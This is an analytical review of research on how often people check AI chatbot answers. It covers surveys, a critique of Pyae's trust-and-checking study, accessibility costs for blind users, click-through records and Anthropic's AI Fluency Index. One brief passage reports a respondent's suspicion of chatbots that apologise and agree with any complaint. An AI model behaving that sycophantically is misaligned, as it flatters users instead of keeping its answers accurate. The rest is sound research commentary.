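The first motive makes the user think the answer is more likely to be wrong. The next two mostly change how serious an error would be. Only the last has much to do with general trust in AI, so a person could trust an assistant highly and still have several reasons to check its answers.

Ou and colleagues also divide the checks into internal and external. Internal checks use features of the AI, the integrity of the content and the user's own expertise. External checks include cross-validation, trying the answer out in practice and further interaction with the AI. It is odd to count further interaction as external, since the new information comes from the same model.

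Expectancy violation, where an answer conflicts with what a person expects, may be an unreliable trigger for checking. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. The researchers point out that these people may not check when the only errors are hard to spot. The true share who check for this reason is probably much higher than 11%. When Warren and colleagues asked whether people fact-check only if an answer seems obviously false, the average was 3.12 on a five-point scale, close to neutral. The same people averaged 3.41 on the statement that they often double-check. Both statements could be fully true of someone only if they often saw answers that seemed obviously false.

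Trust and habit, the two explanations that the theory offers, both appear in people's own accounts. Many told Kelley and colleagues that they check because they know AI makes mistakes or do not trust it, and some had learned this when AI gave them references that did not exist. Others check "just in case", and a few thought that everything needs double-checking, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Both reasons are very close to Pyae's idea of checking without distrust. Other respondents had checked at first but stopped once the answers kept turning out well, as the trust explanation predicts. Kelley and colleagues did not count these groups, so their survey cannot show which is most common.

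In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people with a warmer attitude to AI cross-checked online health information slightly less (a correlation of −0.13). The article's discussion describes this link as positive, but its table shows it is negative. The correlation covers every kind of online source, and attitude accounts for less than 2% of the variation in checking. An effect this small is easy to miss, which may be why Pyae's survey did not detect one.

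Stakes seem to matter more. Warren and colleagues asked how important it would be to know that a chatbot was not confident in its answer. This measures the desire for a warning, and checking only indirectly.

| Topic | Called it important to know |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday information, such as recipes or trips | 59% |
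| Relationship and family advice | 58% |
| Role-playing, entertainment or games | 42% |

The order roughly matches the cost rule, except possibly for relationship advice, which can do lasting damage when it's bad but is also hard to check.

### Why they do not check

Several reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues for not checking are sensible. Some use AI only for entertainment or for tasks where a mistake would not matter. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose, since they use AI to save time. For a question with little at stake, the cost rule also implies not checking.

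Trust is a more doubtful reason not to check. Some people had found the answers "usually pretty accurate", which is some evidence, but they could judge only by the errors they noticed. Others trusted AI because they misunderstood how it works. One wrote, "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". But the internet contains many errors, and a model with access to a correct page can still misreport it.

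Ignorance of AI's mistakes does not seem to be the main reason people don't check its answers. Of all 1,503 respondents, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Ad Council's *GenAI Study*, a summary of the same survey, reports that half of the respondents trust AI output to some extent, so many people evidently hold both views. They see AI as sometimes wrong but usually good enough, which gives them no particular reason to check a given answer.

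Lack of time and not knowing how to check do not stand out either. On the same five-point scale, Warren and colleagues' respondents gave an average rating of 2.92 to the statement that fact-checking AI takes too much time, and 2.70 to being unsure how to do it. A sizeable minority could still strongly agree even when the average is near the middle, and the respondents came from an online panel, so they are probably more at ease with websites than most people.

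### What people make of the warnings

A notice that AI makes mistakes is of little use if most people already know it. Kelley and colleagues showed respondents sample notices and longer explanations, and asked them to use one highlighter for any words they liked or found helpful and another for any they disliked or found unhelpful. The researchers then divided each phrase's likes by its dislikes.

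The instruction to verify the results received about four likes for each dislike. Statements that AI can make mistakes received only about 1.5. People were more unimpressed by these statements than hostile to them, since likes still outnumbered dislikes. Gemini's footnote includes both a statement of this kind and an instruction to verify.

Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give clear advice on checking instead of vague, repeated warnings, though they say new users may need more reminders. This seems right, but highlighting measures which phrases people like, and people could like a notice without checking any more because of it. People also liked phrases about AI constantly improving, so a notice made up of the most popular phrases might read like an advertisement. The researchers recommend telling users about such improvements, which is convenient for Google, one of the survey's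 sponsors, because it sells an AI assistant.

Respondents' requests may be more useful than what they highlighted. Some wanted to know exactly how to check, and how to do it quickly. Others asked how often AI is wrong and on which subjects it is more reliable. An honest answer to the last question would help people decide how much to trust AI on each subject, but none of the sample notices included one.

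### When a check costs more

The time a check takes depends on who is doing it. For *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed 12 blind people as they used AI on spreadsheets with a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud. Each had about two hours to analyse inflation data for 162 countries or to edit a marksheet for 100 students. A screen-reader user has to move through a spreadsheet cell by cell, while a sighted person can glance over it.

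All 12 participants checked the AI's output, and all said they never fully trusted it. They inspected cells by hand, used what they already knew about the data and asked the same model follow-up questions. Nine also gave the output to a second model, but agreement between models sometimes gave participants false confidence. Of the 18 errors the researchers observed, 15 were visual, such as absent charts and wrong colours, and participants still missed about half of these. All but one said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work, which takes away some of the independence the AI was supposed to provide.

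These participants knew that researchers were studying how they check, so they may have been more careful than usual. That makes the errors they missed more informative.

Written instructions can be just as laborious to check. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with 14 blind users about getting technical help from AI. To check a set of instructions, they had to carry out each step, listen to the screen reader's response and often go back to make sure nothing had broken. A check that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes or longer. One participant, suspecting their own mistake, repeated the steps for changing a screen-reader setting two or three times before deciding that the AI was wrong. Trying out an answer is also risky, because a bad change to screen-reader settings can disable the tool the person needs to undo it.

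The cost rule gives a rough idea of the difference. In the earlier example, a five-minute check on a £200 booking cost £1.25 and was worth £8. If the same check takes twenty minutes with a screen reader and catches half the errors instead of 80%, it costs £5 and is worth £5, so it breaks even. These numbers are also illustrative. A blind user who stopped checking such answers would be acting sensibly, given the worse options available.

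In *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision users said they generally could not verify an AI's description of something visual on their own. Checking was easiest when they already knew the subject, which is how one user caught a wrong measurement that the system had given with no sign of uncertainty.

### The errors people notice

In a Pew Research Center survey carried out from 24 to 30 August 2026, 57% of US adults who ever get news from chatbots said they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Only 15% of all US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and 65% never do.

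Other surveys give comparable figures for AI answers in general. In May 2025, 53% of respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey said they had received false or inaccurate responses at least sometimes in the past 30 days. In Bitkom's survey, 42% of people who search with AI said they had at some point received false or invented information. The earlier figure for news and Warren and colleagues' 53% don't show that assistants failed to improve between 2025 and 2026, because the 53% covers everything people ask.

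These numbers measure how often users report errors, so they aren't error rates. They exclude wrong answers that users believed and include right answers that users wrongly rejected. Somebody who opens every source will also find more errors than somebody who opens none, even with the same assistant and questions, so a high number could come from poor answers or from careful users.

People's confidence in their own judgement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Someone who has missed most of the errors would have no grounds to feel less sure. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 45% were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses, and fewer than 5% were not at all confident. The university students who endorsed verification so strongly reported less progress in judging whether an output was correct. One of them described going to authoritative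 sources for data and citations, but said of their ability to evaluate the output, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

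## The survey that calls routine checking governance

In a survey published in July 2026, Aung Pyae of Chulalongkorn University in Thailand found that people who trusted a chatbot less did not check its answers more. If people checked because of distrust, those with the least trust should have checked most. The claim that routine checking is a form of governance rests largely on this finding.

Pyae recruited 153 chatbot users from technology-oriented online communities and did not pay them. Of these, 56% were aged 18 to 24, 70% were students, and 76% came from computing or engineering. Two-thirds used a chatbot every day. Participants rated statements on five-point scales and answered some questions in their own words.

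The survey used one statement for each concept. Trust was measured with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", and checking with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Three other statements covered asking the chatbot to rephrase or improve an answer, feeling comfortable telling it that it is wrong, and preferring to approve its actions before it does anything automatically.

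### Trust and checking side by side

Of the respondents, 67.3% agreed that they double-check before acting, and 10.5% disagreed. Only 36.6% agreed that they generally trust the answers, while nearly half chose the middle of the scale. The correlation between the two ratings was .01, where −1 means one rating always falls as the other rises and +1 means they always rise together. The 95% interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −.15 to +.17. These results don't fit well with a strong or even moderate tendency for trusting people to check less.

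Some respondents described the same combination of trust and checking in their own words. One usually trusts the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but will "always check the response".

Pyae also asked which kinds of output people always verify. Of the respondents, 68.0% chose factual content, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% work-related output and 36.6% creative ideas, while 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Pyae takes this breadth as a sign of routine hygiene. But nearly half the respondents did not choose numbers and nearly a third did not choose facts, which suggests that many are selective about what they check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study, found a similar mixture: 38% of participants said they always verify, 51% verify selectively and 11% never do. The stakes, past experience and knowledge of the subject all influenced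 their choice. This pattern fits the cost rule at least as well as a blanket habit.

### Checking an answer and changing it

Pyae divides what users do with an answer into two kinds of oversight. *Evaluative* oversight means checking the answer without changing it, while *interventionist* oversight means refining, correcting or approving it. Pyae bases this division on how the four practices correlate with other ratings, including satisfaction, which combines how much the chatbot helps with tasks and how enjoyable it is to use.

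| Practice | Kind of oversight | Satisfaction | Felt control | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-checking | Evaluative | .21 | .06 | .01 |
| Refining | Interventionist | .48 | .22 | .23 |
| Correcting | Interventionist | .38 | .30 | .22 |
| Approving actions | Interventionist | .39 | .19 | .19 |

People who often refine answers are clearly more satisfied than those who don't, while people who often double-check are only slightly more satisfied. Pyae concludes that satisfaction comes more from the exchange with the chatbot than from a single finished answer. Satisfaction could also lead to more refining, since people who enjoy using a chatbot probably spend longer improving its answers.

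The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weak. One of the two kinds is measured by a single statement. The statement about correction measures how comfortable people feel correcting a chatbot rather than how often they do it, and the one about approval measures a preference. Asking for a shorter answer may have nothing to do with whether the answer is true. The 95% intervals for satisfaction also overlap, at .05 to .36 for double-checking and .23 to .51 for correcting.

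Respondents rated their satisfaction at 4.22 out of 5 on average, but their sense of control at only 3.33. Pyae calls this gap medium to large (d = 0.72, the average difference divided by the spread of the individual differences). Its exact size depends on the wording of the questions, because a 4 for enjoyment and a 4 for control don't measure the same thing. Pyae explains the gap by saying that users can intervene but their interventions have no lasting effect, as when a chatbot accepts a correction and repeats the mistake the next day.

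Double-checking hardly correlates with felt control (.06), which makes sense because a check can change what the user believes but doesn't change the chatbot.

### Why Pyae calls this governance

Pyae argues that trust and checking are separate processes that run at different speeds. Trust is an attitude that changes slowly as a user sees more of a chatbot's failures, while checking is a fast practice that happens each time someone uses an answer and that the interface and the user's habits sustain. On this view, a person can trust a chatbot and check it at the same time without contradiction.

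Pyae therefore calls checking "routine epistemic governance", the habit of keeping one's beliefs well grounded. In this sense, users govern the chatbot's output when they use it and, through that output, their own beliefs.

For designers, the aim would then be to support the checking that people already do, where much earlier work tried to build enough trust to make it unnecessary. Pyae makes four proposals:

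- *Sources.* Show citations inside the answer, especially next to facts and numbers.
- *Process.* Show the steps of the reasoning and how uncertain the chatbot is.
- *Lasting corrections.* Apply a user's correction to the rest of the conversation and, where appropriate, to later ones, and let the user see that it made a difference.
- *Memory under the user's control.* Let users inspect, change and undo what the chatbot remembers about their preferences.

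The first two would make checking easier, and the last two would make interventions more effective. Pyae presents them as untested hypotheses. They come from what respondents asked for, but the first is based on a question about what would increase people's confidence *without* requiring them to double-check. The most common of the 77 answers was sources. Some who gave that answer may want citations so that they can stop checking, in which case adding citations would reduce the practice that Pyae wants to support. One respondent answered, "Nothing. This is an inherently probabilistic tool."

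Lasting corrections also carry a risk, because a layperson can be wrong when correcting a chatbot. A few respondents worried that a chatbot that learned directly from its users would pick up misinformation. Another respondent was suspicious of chatbots that apologise and go along with any complaint.

### How firm the missing link is

In the abstract, Pyae describes the result as robust across sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with some respondents or assumptions changed. In one, Pyae removed seven people who should not have been in the sample, five because they were under 18 and two because they never used chatbots. The correlation moved from .01 to −.03, a trivial change.

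Pyae also reran the analysis without five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating questions. The correlation became −.12, with an interval from −.28 to +.04. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of people's answers, was −.15. If trust and checking were unrelated, chance would produce a rank correlation at least that far from zero about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so there is still no detectable link, and Pyae is right that the result survived. But most of the interval is now below zero, and its lower end is close to −.30, a common benchmark for a moderate correlation.

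Five people out of 153 could matter so much because the positive and negative contributions to the correlation almost cancelled out. A correlation adds up, over everyone, the product of each person's distances from the two averages. For the whole sample, these products added up to only about 1.3. Somebody who ticked 1 throughout would be 2.2 points below average on trust and 2.83 below on checking, which contributes +6.2. A single respondent like that could turn a slightly negative total into a slightly positive one.

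Careless answering is a known problem with surveys. Kam (2019), in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, explains that people who give identical answers throughout inflate the correlations between unrelated ratings. People who answer at random tend to push correlations towards zero. Pyae's check for identical answers would not catch these random responders, and the survey may well have included some. When Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, hid an instruction to tick "neutral" in a questionnaire for 1,112 Turkish students, 11% failed to follow it. They also cite simulations in which 5% to 10% of careless respondents were enough to change a study's conclusions.

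However, removing the five respondents was not clearly right. The statements about trust and oversight all point in the same direction, so someone who ticked 4 for each may have read them carefully and meant that they trust the chatbot and check it anyway, which is the pattern Pyae describes. Reverse-worded statements would have helped to tell careful respondents from careless ones. Without them, neither .01 nor −.12 is clearly the better estimate.

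The survey was also too small to find a weak link reliably. Pyae calculates that the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .23 or more. By the same method, it would miss a true correlation of −.15 slightly more than half the time, and it would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

### How noisy questions hide a relation

A single statement is a rough measure of an attitude. People misread it, hesitate between 3 and 4, or would answer differently the next day. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, so a reliability of 1 means no noise. Noise in either rating makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and Zhang and Colvin (2024), in *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment*, give the standard correction:

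true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first rating × reliability of the second)

If both of Pyae's statements had a reliability of .6, an observed correlation of −.15 would correspond to a true correlation of −.25. With reliabilities of .8, the true correlation would be −.19, and with .4 it would be −.38.

Nobody has measured the reliability of these two statements, so .6 is an assumption. Zhang and Colvin report that researchers disagree about how reliable single questions are in general. In *Undergraduates' workplace learning in health sciences education*, 20 of 29 single questions had a reliability above .70 and only two were below .65. In *Comparison of the Patient Enablement Instrument (PEI) with two single-item measures*, two questions put to Finnish patients had estimated reliabilities of .76 and .27. A value of .6 is therefore plausible, though perhaps a little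 pessimistic.

The correction can't create a link where there is none, and it turns Pyae's original .01 into only .02. It also widens the uncertainty. With reliabilities of .6, the screened estimate of −.12 becomes −.20, with an interval from −.47 to +.07. Pyae notes that noise tends to weaken associations and says the result is best read as the absence of a moderate or larger inverse relationship. That is a fair reading of the full sample, but the screened sample does not really support it once noise is taken into account.

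Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which also distorts the results. This pushes up all the correlations in a questionnaire, so it could make a weak negative link look like zero. Pyae raises the problem of shared methods for the satisfaction results, which it would exaggerate, but it would also have helped produce the null result for trust and checking.

Yun and Bickmore found a weak negative link between trust and checking, about the same size as Pyae's screened result, so trust may well reduce checking a little. But even if the true correlation were −.25, differences in trust would account for about 6% of the differences in checking. Pyae's more modest point, that trust alone is a poor guide to who checks, would therefore still hold.

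### Who answered, and what they were asked

Many of these respondents are not laypeople on the questions they ask. A computing student who rechecks a calculus result has some training in mathematics and can find an error by working through the steps. A general survey statement about double-checking covers both such questions and those on which the student is a layperson, without separating them. The group also seems to check more than most people. Its average rating for double-checking was 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for a similar statement in the broader American survey by Warren and colleagues.

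Pyae acknowledges that the sample is young, technical and mostly students, and calls for the study to be repeated with other groups, but adds that the result held among self-rated beginners and people outside technical fields. The beginner result is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only about 41 beginners, and a study of that size is likely to detect a correlation only if it is above roughly .4.

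The survey also relies on self-reports, and Pyae concedes that respondents may want to appear careful. They may also not know how often they check. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what people said they used AI for with their actual chat histories, and only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Remembering how often one checks is probably no easier. If trusting people overstated their checking more than others did, perhaps because they feel they ought to be more careful, a real negative link between trust and checking would look weaker in the results or disappear.

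Perhaps the most serious problem is that Pyae asked about trust in general, while people decide separately for each answer whether to check it. Suppose Ana and Ben both trust a chatbot on cooking, distrust it on law, and check only its legal answers. If Ana asks mostly about law and Ben mostly about cooking, Ana will report much more checking than Ben, although they would rate their general trust the same. Distrust explains every check in this example, but a survey like Pyae's would show no link between trust and checking.

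Respondents' accounts suggest that some people check because they distrust particular kinds of answers. Of the 108 who described when they trust or doubt a chatbot, many named specific failures, most often mathematical errors and invented references. One wrote that chatbots had made mistakes in calculus and other mathematics, "so I always recheck final results". This is a standing habit, as Pyae says, but it began with distrust of one kind of answer. Pyae accepts that questions about trust in specific content might reveal relationships that did not show up in answers to the general question.

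*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) offers some evidence on narrower trust. The study gave 96 students information-seeking tasks, recorded whether each one tried to cross-check, and afterwards asked how far they had trusted the information they found. The correlation between trust and cross-checking was −.38. Students were assigned to use AI only, web search only or both, and those with AI only reported the most trust and had the fewest ways to check. Differences between the three groups account for about half of the correlation. Based on the published averages, the correlation within the groups was about −.24. Even the within-group correlation doesn't show that trust came first, because students who cross-check and find a mistake may trust the information less afterwards.

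General trust may also matter. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) logged what people did in an experiment and found that existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. People with high trust were less inclined to check with outside sources.

### The finding and the label

Pyae detected no link between general trust and reported checking among 153 frequent users. Getting from this result to "routine epistemic governance" requires two more steps.

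The first step in the argument is that checking is a habit. Habit would explain the missing link between trust and checking, but so would high stakes or a workplace rule. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues' survey must check every AI response under their company's policy, and presumably would do so at any level of trust. Pyae did not ask whether people check without thinking, or follow anyone over time to see whether they kept checking as their trust grew. The direct evidence for habit comes from the written answers of Pyae's respondents, which Pyae analysed alone and treats only as supporting evidence.

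Some people who are not technical students give similar accounts. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, patients and relatives described cross-checking as standard procedure, and one parent wrote, "I always ask for links or references". Some used a second AI tool as the cross-check, so a firm routine can still be a weak test of the answer. It seems likely that some people check by habit, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

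The second step is to call routine checking governance, and the correlation between trust and checking has no bearing on that. If a larger survey found a true correlation of −.25, many people would still be checking answers regularly, and Pyae could still call it governance. A correlation of exactly zero would show only that people check regardless of how much they trust the chatbot, not that their checks hold it or its maker to any standard, as governance ordinarily does.

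## Behaviour records: how often people open sources or question answers

Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes, but browsing records show that they very rarely open the cited sources. In March 2025, Google users who got an AI Overview clicked one of its sources on about 1% of visits. The surveys and records conflict less than they seem to, mainly because surveys count how many people ever check, while records count how many times they do.

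### Clicks on AI Overviews

The 1% figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without.

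The researchers had a list of the addresses each person visited, but not the result pages. In April they ran every search again and compared the links on the new page with the address the person had visited next. Google may have changed some Overviews in the meantime. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview, the most that Google highlighted on a desktop screen without a further click. On a phone, Google might show no sources until the user tapped "Show more". The researchers counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, whether that person had lost interest or was phoning a pharmacist to check the answer.

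Looking up more information online is the most common check that people report in surveys, but Pew's data groups it with searches on new subjects under "continuing to search Google", so these checks can't be counted separately. The 1% measures how often people open a cited source and is little evidence of how often they check in other ways.

Google also shows Overviews more often for longer searches. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), they appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. People who type long questions may click less anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's general tendency to click. The odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when there was an Overview, though the gap narrowed as searches got longer. They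 do not claim that Overviews caused the difference. Google dismissed the original findings as based on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade news site PPC Land.

An experiment from early 2026 avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 US users install a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, removed Overviews before they appeared. More than 95% of people in the two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. The share of these searches with no such click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved about the same. The Overviews therefore cause people to open fewer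 websites.

The drop in clicks mostly shows that people accept the Overview in place of a website, which is not the same as the Overview causing them to check less. Without an Overview, people usually open a website to get the answer, whereas people who see one already have an answer and may open a website to check it. In about 18 of every 100 searches with an Overview, someone who would otherwise have opened a site opened none, and so probably left with an AI answer they hadn't compared with anything else on the web.

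The two studies also differ on how often people click any link at all. In Pew's data, people clicked a link on about 9% of visits to pages with an Overview, while in the experiment 28% of such searches led to at least one outside website. Pew looked only at the next page a person visited, whereas Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click from the results page. Their participants were also paid, and were fairly active desktop users. In both studies, people rarely clicked the Overview's own links, which drew about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, according to a later *ProMarket* article by Agarwal and Sen. As estimates of how often people check an Overview, the 1% measures one narrow act, and the 28% is a generous upper figure because it includes opening websites of any kind.

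Google has since started giving website owners their own click rates for Overviews and for AI Mode, its conversational search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) compiles these rates for about ten sites. The average was 0.15%, and individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One large site supplied 93% of the data, so the average mostly reflects that site's rate.

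The new rates are even lower than Pew's 1%, but the two aren't comparable, because Google calculates its rates per appearance of a site in an AI answer, and several sites usually appear together. If an answer links to ten sites and one user in 20 opens one of them, then 5% of users have opened a source, while the average site has a click rate of 0.5%. These rates matter to publishers but don't measure what share of users check.

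### Links opened from ChatGPT

Opening links seems to be uncommon in ChatGPT too. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used the measurement firm Comscore's records of desktop browsing in US households from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to an outside website from it.

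The comparison with Google does not measure checking, for the same reason as before. The 5.4% is hard to interpret even on its own, because Shi and colleagues could not see what people typed or what ChatGPT answered. Many sessions will have been about rewriting an email or planning a meal, with no source to open. In others, ChatGPT did not search the web and so gave no links. The records also leave out phones and miss visits when the browser fails to pass on where the visitor came from. The share rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% while OpenAI was making web search available to more users, which suggests that the rate was low partly because of a lack of links to click.

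The share of ChatGPT sessions that led to an outside visit varied with what else people were browsing. It was 13.6% when most of a household's other browsing in the surrounding half hour was on websites for software developers, and 12.9% when most was on sites for academic research. It was among the lowest when the other browsing was mostly on general reference sites, which is arguably where laypeople look things up. Developers and researchers may simply need the linked pages for their work, but laypeople may still open sources less often than the average user.

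When one of these households began to use ChatGPT regularly, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo first rose by about nine a week from a starting level of 35. By weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen to about 14 a week below that level. The early rise may include people looking up what ChatGPT had told them, and the later fall would then fit the theory that checking fades as trust grows. The pattern fits at least as well with people starting a new project, searching more in general for a while, and later asking ChatGPT questions they would once have put to Google. Nobody can separate these explanations without seeing what people asked.

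Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions, study the answers and judge their accuracy. The questions included why leaves change colour in autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers recorded how often the students clicked a reference or hovered over it to see a preview. Both rates stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

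The students were told to judge accuracy, which should have made them check more than usual. But they faced no consequences for judging wrongly, and some probably already knew why leaves change colour. They could also read a source's name without moving the mouse. Ouyang and Narechania do not specify whether their percentages are of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so a click rate of 12% would mean about one opened source per answer if they counted references, but only one answer in eight with any opened source if they counted answers. The study is preliminary, with 12 students from one university and systems from July 2025, but it is consistent with the larger records.

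### Questions asked inside the conversation

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how often users check information within the chat itself, using 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had another Claude model read the conversations and record which of 11 behaviours each one contained. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%.

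Anthropic then compared conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, app or piece of code, with the rest.

| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined the work over several turns | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
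| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

When Claude produced an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. The drop in fact-checking was also larger in relative terms, at about 40%. The smaller group had 1,209 conversations, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

Some of the press misread these numbers. ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) reported the 3.1-point difference as the share of users who question the output. The correct figure is 13%, and it is a share of conversations, not users. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* gave the numbers correctly, but its headline said that polished output makes users less likely to check for errors, which Anthropic does not claim to have shown.

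Anthropic suggests three explanations for the drop. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished, which is the explanation behind the headline. The tasks may also differ, since factual precision matters less in the layout of an app than in a legal analysis. Or people may test an artifact elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The last two seem quite likely to explain a good part of the drop. Running a program is often a better check than asking Claude about it, and it would not appear in the conversation.

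The same limit applies to the 8.7%, because a check appears in these records only if the user writes something that reveals it. Someone who opens a government website, finds that Claude was right and doesn't mention it is counted as not having checked. Many of the visible checks are therefore probably questions put to the same model, which is one of the weaker ways to find an error.

Other features of the study push the rate up. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded anyone who asked one question about a rash and left. It also counted each conversation once, however many answers it contained. If a typical conversation had five answers and users who checked facts checked only one of them, the rate per answer would be under 2%. The users were probably also early adopters, who are comfortable with AI.

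In the table, users refined the work in nearly ten times as many conversations as they visibly checked a fact, which supports Pyae's distinction between refining an answer and checking it. The two are somewhat related, since users questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with refinement and 3.2% of those without. But this doesn't show that refining makes people more critical, because a longer conversation gives them more chances to question something.

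### How the surveys and the records can both be right

Someone who asks an assistant 50 questions a month and checks two of the answers can truthfully say in a survey that they check "sometimes". A complete log would show that they check 4% of answers.

For a whole group, the two figures can be even further apart. Suppose 100 people ask 50 questions each, and 75 of them check two answers while the other 25 check none. A survey would show that 75% of people check, the same share Kelley and colleagues found. The log would show 150 checks for 5,000 answers, or 3%, even though nobody exaggerated in the survey.

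In the ChatGPT records, about a quarter of the households opened at least one link in ten months, even though only about one session in 19 led to a visit. In the survey that Reeves describes, a quarter of British ChatGPT users also say they click through to links. The match is partly luck, because the countries and methods differ, but it shows that people can truthfully say they click through to links even if they do so in very few sessions.

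The person with 50 questions may also be checking sensibly. If the two checked answers were about a medicine and a contract, and the other 48 were about recipes and emails, the cost rule would give a checking rate close to 4%. It would not give that rate if the two checked answers were about recipes. The records can't distinguish these cases because they don't include what the person stood to lose.

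This explanation works well for people who say "sometimes" and less well for those who say "often" or "always". Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries, including the United States, about the same act that Pew recorded. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often click the links in them, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Even if "often" means only three times in ten, the 33% alone would click a source on about 10% of all Overviews, assuming they see as many as everyone else, whereas Pew found 1%.

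Pew's method probably missed some clicks, and Americans may differ from the average of six countries. Respondents may also have counted clicks on the ordinary results below the Overview, which would explain much of the gap. Otherwise, many of them greatly overstated how often they click.

Browser logs can understate how often people check answers, because they miss checks such as comparing an answer with what one already knows, asking a relative, looking at the packet, or typing the question into a different phone. It is hard to say how many checks go unrecorded, but they would have to be extremely common for most answers to be checked. Even if a log missed three out of every four checks, a recorded rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 16%, and 84% of answers would still go unchecked.

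Logs can also overstate checking, because people often click for other reasons. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 51% of people who click from a chatbot to a news source said they wanted more detail, the most common reason. Fewer than half said they click to verify the facts, and The Decoder reports that 43% want to check the source. News readers may be unusual in this respect. ChatGPT sends a larger share of its visitors to online tools than Google does, and people who open a tool probably want to use it rather than check an answer.

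AI Overviews add a further problem because people get them without asking. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), a survey from February of that year, 60% of US adults said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they don't, and 10% were not sure. Someone who scrolls past a summary to the website they wanted has no reason to check it, but the visit still appears in the log as one on which nobody opened a source. If people ignored half of all Overviews, the 1% would rise only to 2% of those they read.

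It seems fairly safe to say that most users check occasionally and that most answers go unchecked. It is unclear how much people's reported checking differs from what they actually do, because the surveys and behaviour records cover different people, products and actions.

### A study that would measure the gap

To measure the gap between reported and actual checking, researchers would need to survey and observe the same people. They could recruit several hundred ordinary users of AI assistants, ask them the usual survey questions about checking, and then, with their consent, record a month of their conversations and browsing on both phone and computer. This is demanding but not unrealistic. Pew's panel agreed to browser tracking, and *LLMs as Oracles* had access to people's chat histories.

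Recordings alone would still miss checks such as reading the packet or asking a sister. The study would also need to pick answers at random and, within a few hours, while people still remember, ask them whether they had read the answer, whether they had used it, what a mistake would have cost them, and whether they had done anything to find out if it was right. The first two questions would identify answers that nobody relied on, so the study could exclude them. The third would help show whether people mainly check the answers that matter. The last would reveal checks that left no trace in the recordings.

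A study that sampled 20 AI answers given to each of 500 people would have 10,000 answers. If people checked 4% of them, the roughly 400 checks would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about a percentage point. The records would also show how often people who say they check "sometimes" actually do so, which might be for 2% of the answers they receive or 20%.

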